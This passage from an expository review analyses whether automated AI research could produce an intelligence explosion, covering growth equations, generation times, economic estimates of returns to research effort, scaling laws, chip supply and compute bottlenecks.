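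Real processes can behave in much the same way. Sandberg and colleagues simulated two epidemics, each in a population with a small group and a large one. In one, most of the large group was immune. In the other, nobody in the large group was immune, but those infected took ten days to become contagious. The case counts matched for about 18 days and then diverged sharply. AI research may also mix tasks that are easy to automate with tasks that are hard. If so, early measurements would come mostly from the easy tasks and reveal little about the hard ones.

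They also tested a curve that really is logistic, with a ceiling of 1. They took five readings from before the midpoint, added random errors, and estimated the ceiling on the assumption that it lay between 0 and 2. Over 500 repetitions, the average estimate was 0.88, or 1.04 when they supplied the true growth rate. These averages make the method look better than it is, because guessing the middle of the permitted range without using the data would have given exactly the right answer. They also warn that any single estimate is far less certain than the average. *Trying to fit a logistic curve* reports a similar test, in which using data from only the left-hand side of the curve could make the fit fail completely or produce very wide margins of error. A few readings spread along the whole curve worked better than many at one end.

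These errors also tend to be underestimates. According to Sandberg and colleagues, forecasters who fit sigmoids to early data tend to place the turning point close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and many later forecasters announced an imminent peak while production kept rising. In July 2020 one group fitted a logistic model to the COVID-19 pandemic and predicted about 14 million infections in total, but by the following year there had been at least ten times as many.

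The paper therefore recommends treating an early estimate of the ceiling as a minimum, unless there is reason to think that growth is strongly constrained from the start. The best way to improve the estimate is to use knowledge from outside the data. In an epidemic, the size of the population gives forecasters a ceiling before the first case. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI. A test with a top score of 100% has a known ceiling, but that is a limit on the score rather than on AI's capability.

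None of this supports using an exponential as a long-range forecast. An exponential has no ceiling, so it is certain to be wrong eventually. We can estimate the growth rate from early data, which makes the exponential a reasonable guide to the next year or two. But we can't tell from those data whether growth will level off at twice today's level or a million times it.

### Faster than exponential, with no final date

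In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, every curve that outpaces all exponentials also reaches infinity at a finite date, so models that use this equation can't separate the two behaviors. For instance, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) defines an explosion as self-sustaining acceleration and notes that, in this model, exactly the same conditions produce an infinity.

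Ord argues that this is a product of the equation. Raising *A* to a power is convenient, but other formulas are possible, and some of them accelerate for ever without becoming infinite. His main example is

dA/dt = A log A

The extra factor, the logarithm of *A*, grows very slowly but without limit, so the growth rate has no upper limit. If *A* starts at 2, it reaches 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two, 1.1 million after three and 27 quadrillion after four, but it is finite at every date. Doubling times shrink roughly in proportion to 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, like the series of 12, 6, 4 and 3 months in the earlier table of outcomes.

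A general test for telling the two kinds of growth apart is to add up the time each small gain takes, from the starting level to infinity. Each gain takes a time equal to its size divided by the speed at that level. If the total is finite, growth is singular and reaches infinity in that time. If the total has no limit, growth never reaches infinity, however steep the curve becomes. The total is finite when the speed is proportional to A², but not when it is proportional to A log A.

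A formula like this could arise if *A* is the number of AI researchers and each becomes slightly more productive as the population grows, because they learn from one another's work. The inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred this form for a similar reason, although he is famous for predicting a "singularity". But Ord concedes that growth takes this form only under a narrow range of conditions, and could easily become slower if ideas get harder to find or researchers duplicate one another's work. This argument would matter little if it were his only one.

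### Generation time

His stronger argument starts from the fact that improvement comes in steps, whereas the equations so far assume that every tiny gain in ability immediately speeds up the next. A company has to design, train and test a new system before that system can help build its successor. The time this takes is called the generation time.

Suppose that each round adds A² to the current level, A. Starting from 1, the levels are 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. In the continuous version of this process, A becomes infinite just as the first round ends. In the stepwise version, A grows extremely fast, but each round adds a finite amount. If every round takes at least some fixed minimum time, even a second, only a finite number of rounds fit into any finite period, so singular growth is impossible no matter how much each round adds.

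Singular growth requires infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite time, so the generation time must shrink towards zero fast enough to keep the total finite. Rounds of 1, ½, ¼ and ⅛ of a year, and so on, shrink fast enough, as in Solomonoff's model, but rounds of 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼ of a year, and so on, do not. Ord calls this requirement the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes divide a journey into infinitely many steps.

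The only other requirement is that the gains add up without limit. They can shrink from round to round, provided they don't shrink too fast. A loop with small, dwindling gains can therefore become singular if its rounds speed up enough, but without that speed-up even huge gains are not sufficient. Doubling time is a poor guide because it combines the size of the gains with the length of the rounds. If a company took six months over every new model, and each model brought a bigger leap than the last, the doubling time could fall towards zero while the rounds got no shorter. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a review of research on self-improving systems, also warns that larger gains in one generation do not necessarily shorten the next.

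Generation times in AI vary enormously. Designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips might take decades. Improving the main training run of a language model takes months. Redesigning the software that gives a finished model its tools and instructions can take seconds. The fastest loops change only a small part of the system, and Ord expects them to run out of improvements soon if the model itself stays the same. He thinks it highly unlikely that people or machines could bring the generation time of the whole process arbitrarily close to zero.

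This is a convincing argument that growth can't become infinite by a finite date, but a much weaker reason for comfort, since a minimum generation time of a few days would still allow decades of progress in a year. It also changes which kind of growth deserves attention. In the smooth equations, acceleration without such a date was a narrow special case. Once the steps in the loop have a minimum length, any self-sustaining acceleration has to take that form.

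### How the choice of scale changes the curve

All these classifications depend on a natural way to measure *A*, and AI doesn't have one. As with the chess ratings, the same progress can be exponential on one scale and a straight line on another, so two people can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether progress is accelerating.

Singular growth is less sensitive to this choice of measure. If *A* passes every finite level before a certain date, so does the logarithm of *A*. Ord shows that the same holds for any two measures that each grow without limit whenever the other does.

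Some measures don't go together in this way, however, and one of them can become infinite without anything dramatic happening. If an AI starts out getting 95% of its tasks right and its accuracy rises by one percentage point a month, it fails once in 20 tasks at first. Over the next four months it fails once in 25 tasks, then once in 33, 50 and 100, and in the fifth month it doesn't fail at all. The average number of tasks between failures has followed a hyperbola to infinity, while the accuracy has risen in a straight line and stopped at 100%.

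METR's time horizon, the length of task an AI completes half the time, is somewhat similar. An infinite horizon would mean the AI could reliably do the kinds of task in the test, however long they were. That AI could still be poor at learning from experience or having original ideas, and another system might solve harder problems with much less computing power. The horizon also measures how long a system can keep going rather than how fast it works, so even an infinite value would not necessarily shorten the generation time.

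The choice of scale also makes it harder to detect a runaway early. Jafari and colleagues propose that companies estimate *p* from their own records by checking how steeply the speed of improvement rises with ability. A value above 1 would be a warning, and anything lower or equal to 1 would be reassuring. They state that rescaling individual test results leaves *p* unchanged, but in general it doesn't. For example, *p* is 1 for an exponential curve but 0 for the logarithm of that curve. Moving the zero point can also change the estimate. If somebody adds 1 to every score on an exponential that starts at 1, the estimate of *p* starts at 2 and gradually falls towards 1, even though the underlying progress is the same.

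Ord's more basic objection is that whether growth reaches infinity in finite time depends on how its speed rises with ability all the way up, and measurements cover only the part that has already happened. Slow growth now could give way to faster growth later, or the reverse. Suppose a measure of AI grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. This is faster than exponential, and it might look like the start of a hyperbola. If the pattern continued, the measure would rise about 310-fold in a year but never reach infinity. Ord still counts an exponent above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 as some evidence against. But without strong assumptions about the equation, no measurement over a limited range can confirm an explosion or rule one out. The rough measurements available are least useful near an exponent of 1, where tiny differences decide the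 outcome.

### From runaway to plateau

Ord sketches a four-phase path, which he considers quite plausible, for an explosion that cannot reach infinity. At first, people do the research and progress is exponential at human speed. Then AI takes over more of the work and shortens the generation time, so the growth rate climbs and progress becomes faster than exponential. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, progress is exponential again, but at machine speed. Finally, ability approaches a ceiling and the curve flattens.

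To see how these phases fit together with some invented numbers, suppose that AI software doubles in quality with each round of the loop. The first four rounds take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, as in the singular case of the earlier table, but no round can take less than a month. In month 24, when quality would otherwise have become infinite, the software is only 32 times as good as at the start. But it is now doubling every month, and without a ceiling it would be about 130,000 times as good by month 36. It would double twelve times in the third year, which would have taken people twelve years at their original pace.

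If the ceiling is a million times the starting level, the curve flattens during the fourth year and in hindsight is an S-curve with an intelligence explosion in the middle. If the ceiling is only 50 times the starting level, growth levels off soon after month 24, before the machine-speed phase has properly begun. The two paths are almost impossible to tell apart for most of the first two years. A forecaster who fitted a sigmoid in month 24 might put the ceiling at about 64, twice the current level. That estimate would be nearly right if the true ceiling were 50, but too low by a factor of more than 15,000 if it were a million.

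The ceiling may be far below the limits of intelligence. Ord lists several lower limits that growth could reach first. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best possible algorithm. Training data may lack information that nobody has written down. The first system may have flaws that its successors inherit. Different explosions could therefore stop at different levels of capability, and the resulting AI might be very capable in some fields and ordinary in others.

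A prediction that progress will follow an S-curve is therefore of little use without an estimate of how high the curve will rise and how fast. Ord thinks that research at ten times its old pace could be dangerously fast even if it didn't accelerate after the initial jump. He suggests that governments might require the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and for the later stage in which models learn from tasks with checkable answers.

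## Economic models of AI improving its own software

Economists use the equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 to study why it takes ever more researchers to keep a technology improving at a steady pace. With one substitution, it also describes AI systems that do their own research. Chan and colleagues write it as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here *A* is the quality of AI software, and *E* is effective research effort, the amount of useful research labour at a given time. The stock of chips stays fixed, and the equation leaves out any shortage of data or of computing power for experiments.

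The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much extra researchers speed up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number multiplies the rate by only about 1.5, because some researchers duplicate one another's work.

The exponent β (beta) determines how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of software quality, A^(−β) × E^λ. If β is 1, the growth rate for a team of fixed size halves each time software quality doubles. If β is 0, ideas get no harder to find, and the same team can maintain its growth rate forever.

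While people do the research, *E* depends on how many researchers companies employ. Once AI does all of it, *E* depends on *A*. Some software improvements let an AI of the same ability run on half the computing power, so the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Others make training more efficient, so the same chips produce a more capable AI. Chan and colleagues assume that research labour grows in proportion to *A* in this case too, though they call the assumption potentially questionable. Effort is then proportional to quality, or E = kA, and putting this into the equation gives

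dA/dt = cA^(1+λ−β)

where *c* is a constant. This is the general growth equation again, with the growth exponent *p* equal to 1 + λ − β. Without the loop the exponent would be only 1 − β, so full automation raises it by λ. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β. The returns to research effort, *r*, are λ ÷ β, so the condition for acceleration is an *r* above 1.

We can estimate *r* from past data, before any AI does research alone. If software quality and the number of researchers have both grown at steady rates, the extra effort must have exactly offset the growing difficulty, and *r* is the growth rate of quality divided by the growth rate of effort. For example, if quality doubles every 12 months and the number of researchers doubles every 18, *r* is 1.5.

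The constant *k* determines how many AI researchers there are at the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. Models in one test of AI research used about 500,000 tokens on tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the two gives a workforce of 20 million, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million, if expert-level AI needs no more computing power than today's systems. It might need far more. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider systems that need thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thinking. Ten million of those would do the work of only a few thousand people. A smaller workforce would make the loop start more slowly, but wouldn't change whether it speeds up or slows down afterwards.

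### Harder ideas and high returns

The main evidence that β is above zero comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020). As Chan and colleagues summarise it, fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have needed substantially more research labour to keep up the same rate of progress. For example, semiconductor research grew eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

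This work doesn't show that *r* is below 1, though people often cite it against an intelligence explosion. Eighteenfold growth is a little over four doublings of effort, and transistor counts doubled about 21 times in those 43 years, which gives an *r* of about 5. Eth and Davidson report similar figures from an earlier study by Davidson, about 7 for computing hardware over the long run and 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022. These figures compare the price of computing power with research spending, and they are probably too high, because some of the savings came from factory experience and larger production runs. Spending also includes equipment, whereas a software loop adds only labour. Even so, chips show that a technology can become much harder to improve while each doubling of effort still yields several doublings of performance.

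### An acceleration and a fade-out

Chan and colleagues calculate an example of acceleration using the averages of Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three fields of AI. These are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, which give an *r* of about 1.4. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, based on a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone take to double training efficiency. Each doubling of quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), or 2^0.39, which is about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before.

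In the table's comparison case, λ is 0.8 and β is 1, so *r* is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last (a factor of 2^0.2).

| Doubling | Months if λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 | Months if λ = 0.8 and β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 5.9 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 6.8 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 7.8 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 9.0 |
| 7 | 0.9 | 10.3 |
| 8 | 0.7 | 11.9 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 13.6 |
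| Total | 17 | 75 |

Both columns end after nine doublings, with software 512 times as good as at the start. The accelerating case takes about a year and a half, and by then a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks. The other case takes more than six years. At a constant 4.5 months per doubling, it would take about three years and four months.

The accelerating case uses a λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. Each new researcher would have to make the others more productive instead of getting in their way, a possibility Tadepalli excludes by capping λ at 1. The choice of λ affects the timing because *r* determines only whether progress accelerates, while the gap between λ and β determines how quickly. If we keep *r* at about 1.4 but lower λ to 0.6, then β is 0.43 and each doubling takes 89% as long as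 the last. Progress then takes about 37 months to become ten times as fast, instead of about 17, and by that point software has become about a million times better instead of a few hundred times. The 17-month figure therefore depends heavily on a value of λ that is hard to believe.

### How a burst can occur without a runaway

Both columns start from today's pace, but full automation could also add a huge number of researchers at once. Suppose effort rises tenfold overnight in the fading case. Progress immediately becomes 10^0.8, or 6.3, times as fast, and the next doubling takes three weeks instead of 4.5 months. Software then doubles about nine times in the first year, four times in the second and two and a half times in the third, compared with 2.7 times a year at the old pace. So even though an *r* below 1 rules out self-sustaining acceleration, software could still make more than three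 years of progress in one year before slowing to about its old pace by the third.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate the initial jump in the pace of software progress. They imagine AI that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much labour, but the copies duplicate some of one another's work and have no extra chips for experiments. With the exponents Davidson and Houlden think most likely, the 30 copies speed up progress by a factor of 2.8 and the faster thinking by a factor of 5.5, for a combined factor of about 15. Their final estimate, which also draws on surveys of AI researchers, has a median of 8 and a range of 2 to 32.

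In Davidson and Houlden's model, *r* also falls steadily as software approaches a ceiling, which they estimate is 6 to 16 years of progress away at recent rates. If *r* starts at their median of 1.2, it drops below 1 about a sixth of the way to the ceiling, counted in doublings, and progress starts to slow. They estimate about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. Half of recent AI progress has come from extra computing power, so three years of overall progress would require six years' worth of software improvements. The initial jump accounts for much of the result. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and advise readers not to trust the exact numbers.

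### Estimates of the returns to research effort

Many later estimates build on *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), in which Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho compared software progress with research effort in several fields. Eth and Davidson list the central results as 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of finding the best plan under constraints), 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for how little data game-playing systems need, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. They give most weight to computer vision because it uses the same kind of neural networks as today's leading AI and its progress is measured in computing power, but its 90% range still runs from 0.8 to 2.4.

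Eth and Davidson added a rough estimate for algorithms in general. On large datasets, the typical algorithm has become 28% more efficient each year, while programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States have grown by about 7% a year, which suggests an *r* of 4. They also argued that figures for training efficiency exclude gains in capability and improvements that developers make after the main training run. Their best guess was an *r* of about 1 to 4.

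| Estimate | Central value | Range | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | None given | 1–4 | Progress and research effort in several fields, raised by judgement |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Computer vision, with five adjustments |
| Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Computer chess |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Language models, with authors of papers as the measure of effort |
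| Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Computer vision, with the same measure |

The ranges don't all mean the same thing. Ho and Whitfill's are 90% intervals, including one from 0.38 to 2.71 for their remaining field, reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error. Tadepalli calculated a 95% interval for chess from a standard error, while Davidson and Houlden simply set their limits at one third and three times their central value. Of all these intervals, only the one for language models lies entirely above 1.

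The estimates are also less independent than they appear in the table. Davidson and Houlden start from the same figure of 1.4 for computer vision that Eth and Davidson emphasise. They double it to 2.8 because more efficient training also produces more capable models, and raise it to 4 for improvements after the main training run. They then lower it to 3 because the supply of chips for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers would no longer have ever larger machines on which to find easy improvements. They subtract another 0.5 because returns would probably worsen by 2030, which leaves 1.2. They have a reason for each step, but the adjustments are much larger than the gap between 1.2 and 1. Without the doubling for capability, the estimate would be about 0.9 even before the last deduction.

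### Weak measures of research effort

Erdil and colleagues measured research effort by counting authors who had published papers on both computer vision and deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks. Ho and Whitfill used similar counts. Chan and colleagues point out that a narrow definition of the field leaves out people elsewhere whose ideas the field uses, while a broad one includes people who contribute nothing to it. This biases *r* only if the number of people counted grows at a different rate from the number who contribute, but the bias can then be large. If software quality and the number of specialists in the field both double every year, counting only the specialists gives an *r* of 1. If the total number of people who contribute useful ideas doubles only every two years, counting all of them gives an *r* of 2.

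Estimates of *r* based on staff growth vary just as widely. In Tadepalli's calibration, AI becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year. He compares this with staff numbers at leading AI companies, which have been growing about 2.4-fold a year, and gets an *r* of 1.07. He also reports that research and engineering staff across the sector grow by only about 23% a year, which would give an *r* of about 4.4. If growth in computing power for experiments also counts as research effort, *r* is about 0.8.

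A more serious problem is that the estimates come from years in which companies added chips very quickly, so they may credit researchers with gains that the chips made possible. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, which greatly outperforms older designs on large machines but is only slightly better on small ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues retrained older designs with and without particular innovations for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). According to Tadepalli, the team accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which a factor of about 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depended on scale. The other changes produced a 2.6-fold gain over the entire period, or about 9% a year.

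With a fixed stock of chips, researchers could have achieved more than that small remainder, which by itself would put *r* far below 1. The large machines already exist, so a software loop would start with today's chips and could keep looking for improvements that work well on them. But it would no longer gain access to new scales every year, each with its own easy discoveries. Chan and colleagues conclude that *r* is lower when computing power grows slowly or not at all, but nobody has measured how much lower.

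Other omissions could make the true value higher. Most estimates ignore improvements made after the main training run. Researchers' capability may also matter more than their number, since even a vast number of mediocre researchers may not replace one brilliant one.

All these estimates also assume that an equation that fits slow growth still holds when growth is extremely fast. Economists have tested it on growth of a few percent a year, not on workforces that multiply many times over in a year. Cunningham and colleagues write that researchers still need to measure the returns when growth isn't steady, as it wouldn't be during an explosion.

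### Capability and efficiency as separate conditions

The standard equation combines the quality and number of AI researchers in a single number. Tadepalli objects that this treats enough first-year computer science students as equal to Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's early GPT models. His October 2026 model therefore separates capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, its research output on those tasks per unit of computing power used to run the AI researchers (not to train new models).

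Research in this model needs many kinds of task, and extra work on one only partly makes up for too little of another. If efficiency improves but capability doesn't, AI does its share of the work in ever greater quantities while the remaining tasks wait for people. This resembles the limit in Amdahl's law, except that the model lets plentiful AI work partly replace scarce human work. It measures this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, and the most that research can achieve is

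human research capacity ÷ (share of tasks only people can do)^(1 ÷ (1 − σ)).

If σ is 0, one kind of work can't replace another at all, and automating 90% of tasks can increase output at most tenfold, as in Amdahl's law. At Tadepalli's preferred value of 0.61, the limit is more than 300-fold. In both cases, the limit rises only if the share of tasks left to people keeps shrinking.

If AI becomes more capable but not more efficient, a fixed stock of chips can't run a growing number of AI researchers, and those researchers are spread more thinly as AI becomes able to do more kinds of task. Progress slows because the same amount of labour has to solve ever harder problems. An explosion therefore requires both kinds of improvement, and the slower one determines whether it happens.

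Tadepalli defines *r* separately for efficiency and capability. Efficiency returns measure how many times the supply of AI research labour doubles when cumulative research doubles, and capability returns measure how many times the limit on output doubles. Both must exceed 1.

For efficiency, he combined four estimates. He gave half the weight to the fall in the computing power needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. He split the other half among estimates for training language models, for training image-recognition systems, and for the gains that Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found to be independent of scale. This gave efficiency returns of 1.07, barely above the threshold.

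No list of all AI research tasks exists, so Tadepalli estimated capability from METR's time horizon, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He attributed 46% of that growth to software and the rest to larger training runs. He assumed that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none longer, and estimated from the lengths of the tasks in METR's tests that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. This produced capability returns of 3.45, well above the threshold.

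That 60% is based on little data. Tadepalli fitted it to the 15 test tasks that measured longer than four hours, the longest of which took people 18.5 hours. When he included all tasks longer than one hour, the figure dropped to about 30%. That would cut the capability returns to about 1.4, still above 1. But METR's tasks have automatic scoring and a clear scope, unlike much real research. If the hardest research tasks are different in kind rather than just longer, the true returns could be lower still.

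### Why 49% of draws is not a 49% chance

Because each input is uncertain, Tadepalli ran a simulation with 200,000 draws. Each draw used a random value from a range for every input and checked whether both returns exceeded 1. Both did in 49% of draws, only capability did in 37%, only efficiency did in 7%, and neither did in 7%. Checking just one return would have given a higher percentage, 56% for efficiency or 85% for capability.

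The 49% is the share of combinations that pass when Tadepalli draws from ranges he chose to cover the published evidence, and he warns that it is not the probability of an explosion. Different ranges would change the figure, even with no new facts about AI. The central value for the efficiency returns would have been about 1.36 if he had used only the estimate from science questions, and about 0.1 if he had used only the gains that don't depend on scale.

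The model also omits the computing power needed for experiments, and a shortage of it could prevent an explosion that happens in the simulation. AI with better research taste than any person is also left out, and could cause an explosion even when the simulation shows none. Because some tasks always remain for people, the model can't describe full automation, which Chan and colleagues take as their starting point.

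Of the inputs, the rate of efficiency progress matters most. Learning its true value would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24%. An explosion occurred in 85% of the fifth of draws with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of the slowest fifth. At Tadepalli's central estimate, lowering the efficiency returns by about 6% would rule out an explosion.

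### Falling prices and better software

In *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025), Cottier, Snodin and colleagues at Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given level of performance, such as GPT-4's on a mathematics test, has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task and the level. If even the slowest of these falls, ninefold a year, came entirely from more efficient software, Tadepalli's efficiency returns would be about 2.6 instead of 1.07, which would make the case for an explosion much stronger.

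But prices also fall for other reasons. Better hardware lowers the cost by a factor of about 1.3 a year, according to Tadepalli, and companies can accept smaller profit margins as competition increases. His main source for efficiency, *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), separates these effects for models whose weights anyone can download, and finds that better algorithms make a fixed level of performance about three times cheaper each year. Algorithms and hardware together would account for a roughly fourfold fall, well short of even ninefold. The rest may come from pricing, the choice of models and tests, or software gains that the study missed. The leading companies' own systems may be improving faster, but outsiders can see only their prices.

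Some of the remaining fall comes from spending more on training to make a model cheaper to run. A company can train a small model on the output of a large one, or on far more data than would normally be worthwhile. Tadepalli cites an estimate that getting a model to run on a tenth of the computing power in this way takes 10 to 100 times as much computing power for training. A company with a fixed stock of chips could use this method to run more AI researchers, but it couldn't keep multiplying the computing power it uses for training to repeat the gain. Prices could therefore fall very quickly for several years without showing that the software loop can sustain itself.

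### Loops that include hardware

Real companies will not stop buying chips when AI takes over their research, and AI can help to design better ones. This adds a second feedback loop, which changes the condition for acceleration. Suppose that doubling all the research ever done produces 0.8 doublings of software quality. Progress from software alone would then fade out. If the same doubling of research, partly devoted to chips, also produces 0.5 doublings of available computing power, the number of AI researchers, which depends on both, doubles 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 times. The combined loop then accelerates, even though neither part could do so alone.

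Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek study such loops in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), treating AI as one sector of an economy in which progress in each sector helps the others. They find, according to Chan and colleagues, that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle set off an explosion even if some tasks remain hard to automate for a long time. They define an explosion as singular growth in quantities such as research labour and economic output. Chan and colleagues add that there is no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow progress. Cunningham and colleagues, whose model includes feedback through the wider economy, have also not yet estimated from data whether such a loop would sustain itself.

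The high historical returns in chip research make the combined loop look very strong on paper, but these equations leave out the time each new generation takes, which is much longer for chips than for software. Adding hardware therefore makes sustained acceleration more likely, but its effect would take years rather than months.

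## Scaling and the limits set by compute, data and time

AI companies have increased their computing power, or compute, by buying more chips designed by people, without waiting for AI to design better ones. About half of recent AI progress has come from this extra compute. Researchers describe its effect with scaling laws, which are formulas they fit to training runs of different sizes.

### What a thousandfold increase buys

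A language model learns by predicting the next word of a text, and its error measures how badly it predicts. Some of the error never goes away, because nobody can guess every word that a person will write. The rest falls as a power of the compute used in training:

error above the floor = constant × compute^(−*a*)

The exponent *a* is small. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured it at 0.093 for small transformers, and the earlier studies they cite report values from 0.092 to 0.154. The table uses 0.1.

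| Training compute | Error above the floor | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | – |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 10,000 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a fifth of the remaining error, so halving the error takes a thousand times as much. With an exponent of 0.154, it would take only about 90 times as much.

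Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At an exponent of 0.1, this growth cuts the remaining error by 15% every year. Progress is steady only because compute keeps multiplying. If a company instead added its starting amount of compute each year, the first tenfold increase would take nine years and the next tenfold increase would take another ninety.

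Ability tends to improve as prediction error falls, though the two are not the same. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many tests into one measure of ability. An estimate that Cunningham and colleagues take from Epoch AI's data implies that every tenfold increase in training compute has added about 15 points to the index, and that gain has stayed nearly constant over many orders of magnitude. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7 and 16 more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025.

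### A slower supply of chips

The supply of AI chips is still growing very fast, but more slowly than before. In October 2026 Josh You of Epoch AI reported, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips.

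These figures are for additions to the stock of chips. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that the stock itself has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock's growth will slow to that rate, and it may nearly have done so already. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* puts the latest annual growth in computing capacity at 2.6-fold. The capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold because newer chips run models better than their raw speed suggests. A company can therefore add AI researchers faster than it adds compute for their experiments.

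One company's compute can also grow faster than the world's supply for a while if the company takes a larger share of it. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's spending on compute is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic now spends close to $40 billion a year. Five more years of fourfold growth would take that to about $40 trillion, more than the United States produces in a year, so this rate can't last. Research also competes with customers for chips. Sevilla (2026) finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it.

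Suppose the compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year and software becomes three times as efficient each year. The combined increase is fifteenfold a year. If growth in compute slows to 2.5-fold while software improves as before, the combined increase falls to 7.5-fold. On a scale like the index, where equal multiples bring equal gains, progress then runs at about three quarters of its old pace, so three years' progress takes four. Software would have to improve sixfold a year to make up the difference. If compute stopped growing altogether, progress would fall to about 40% of its old pace.

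Such a slowdown would make a chart of ability over time start to flatten like the upper half of an S-curve, even though AI would be nowhere near a limit on intelligence. The curve would level off completely only if software stopped improving too. The calculation assumes that the pace of software progress doesn't depend on the supply of chips, and that assumption may well be wrong.

### Whether researchers can replace experiments

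AI research needs labour to produce ideas and compute to test them. A software intelligence explosion would multiply the research labour while the compute stayed fixed. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well research labour and experimental compute can replace each other, using the elasticity of substitution, σ.

The table shows how σ affects total research effort when compute stays fixed and labour grows, assuming the two are equally important at the start.

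| Research labour | Effort if σ = 0.5 | Effort if σ = 1 | Effort if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |
| Unlimited | 2 | No limit | No limit |

When σ is below 1, even an infinite number of AI researchers can't push effort past a fixed ceiling. The loop could then accelerate only if software became easier to improve as it got better, which is the opposite of what economists have found in other fields. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible because, if so, human researchers could have started an explosion without AI. When σ is above 1, there is no ceiling, and the outcome depends on whether the returns to research effort, *r*, exceed 1.

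The ceiling still allows a one-off burst in research effort. With σ at 0.5 and compute given a weight of a half, effort can double. If compute's weight were a tenth, effort could rise as much as tenfold.

Whitfill and Wu collected 27 observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year. They looked at how the companies' mix of staff and compute changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. In their first version, σ was 2.58, meaning that when staff became 1% more expensive relative to compute, companies used about 2.6% more compute per employee. This made the two strong substitutes.

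The second version counts experiments instead of raw compute, and assumes that a useful experiment must grow along with the frontier model. Its estimate of σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The two versions reached opposite results from the same spending because prices moved in opposite directions. In both, wages made up a shrinking share of spending. In the first version, compute was getting cheaper, so companies seemed to be switching to the cheaper input. In the second, experiments were getting more expensive because frontier models grew faster than the price of compute fell. Companies still spent a growing share on experiments, which suggests they couldn't do without them.

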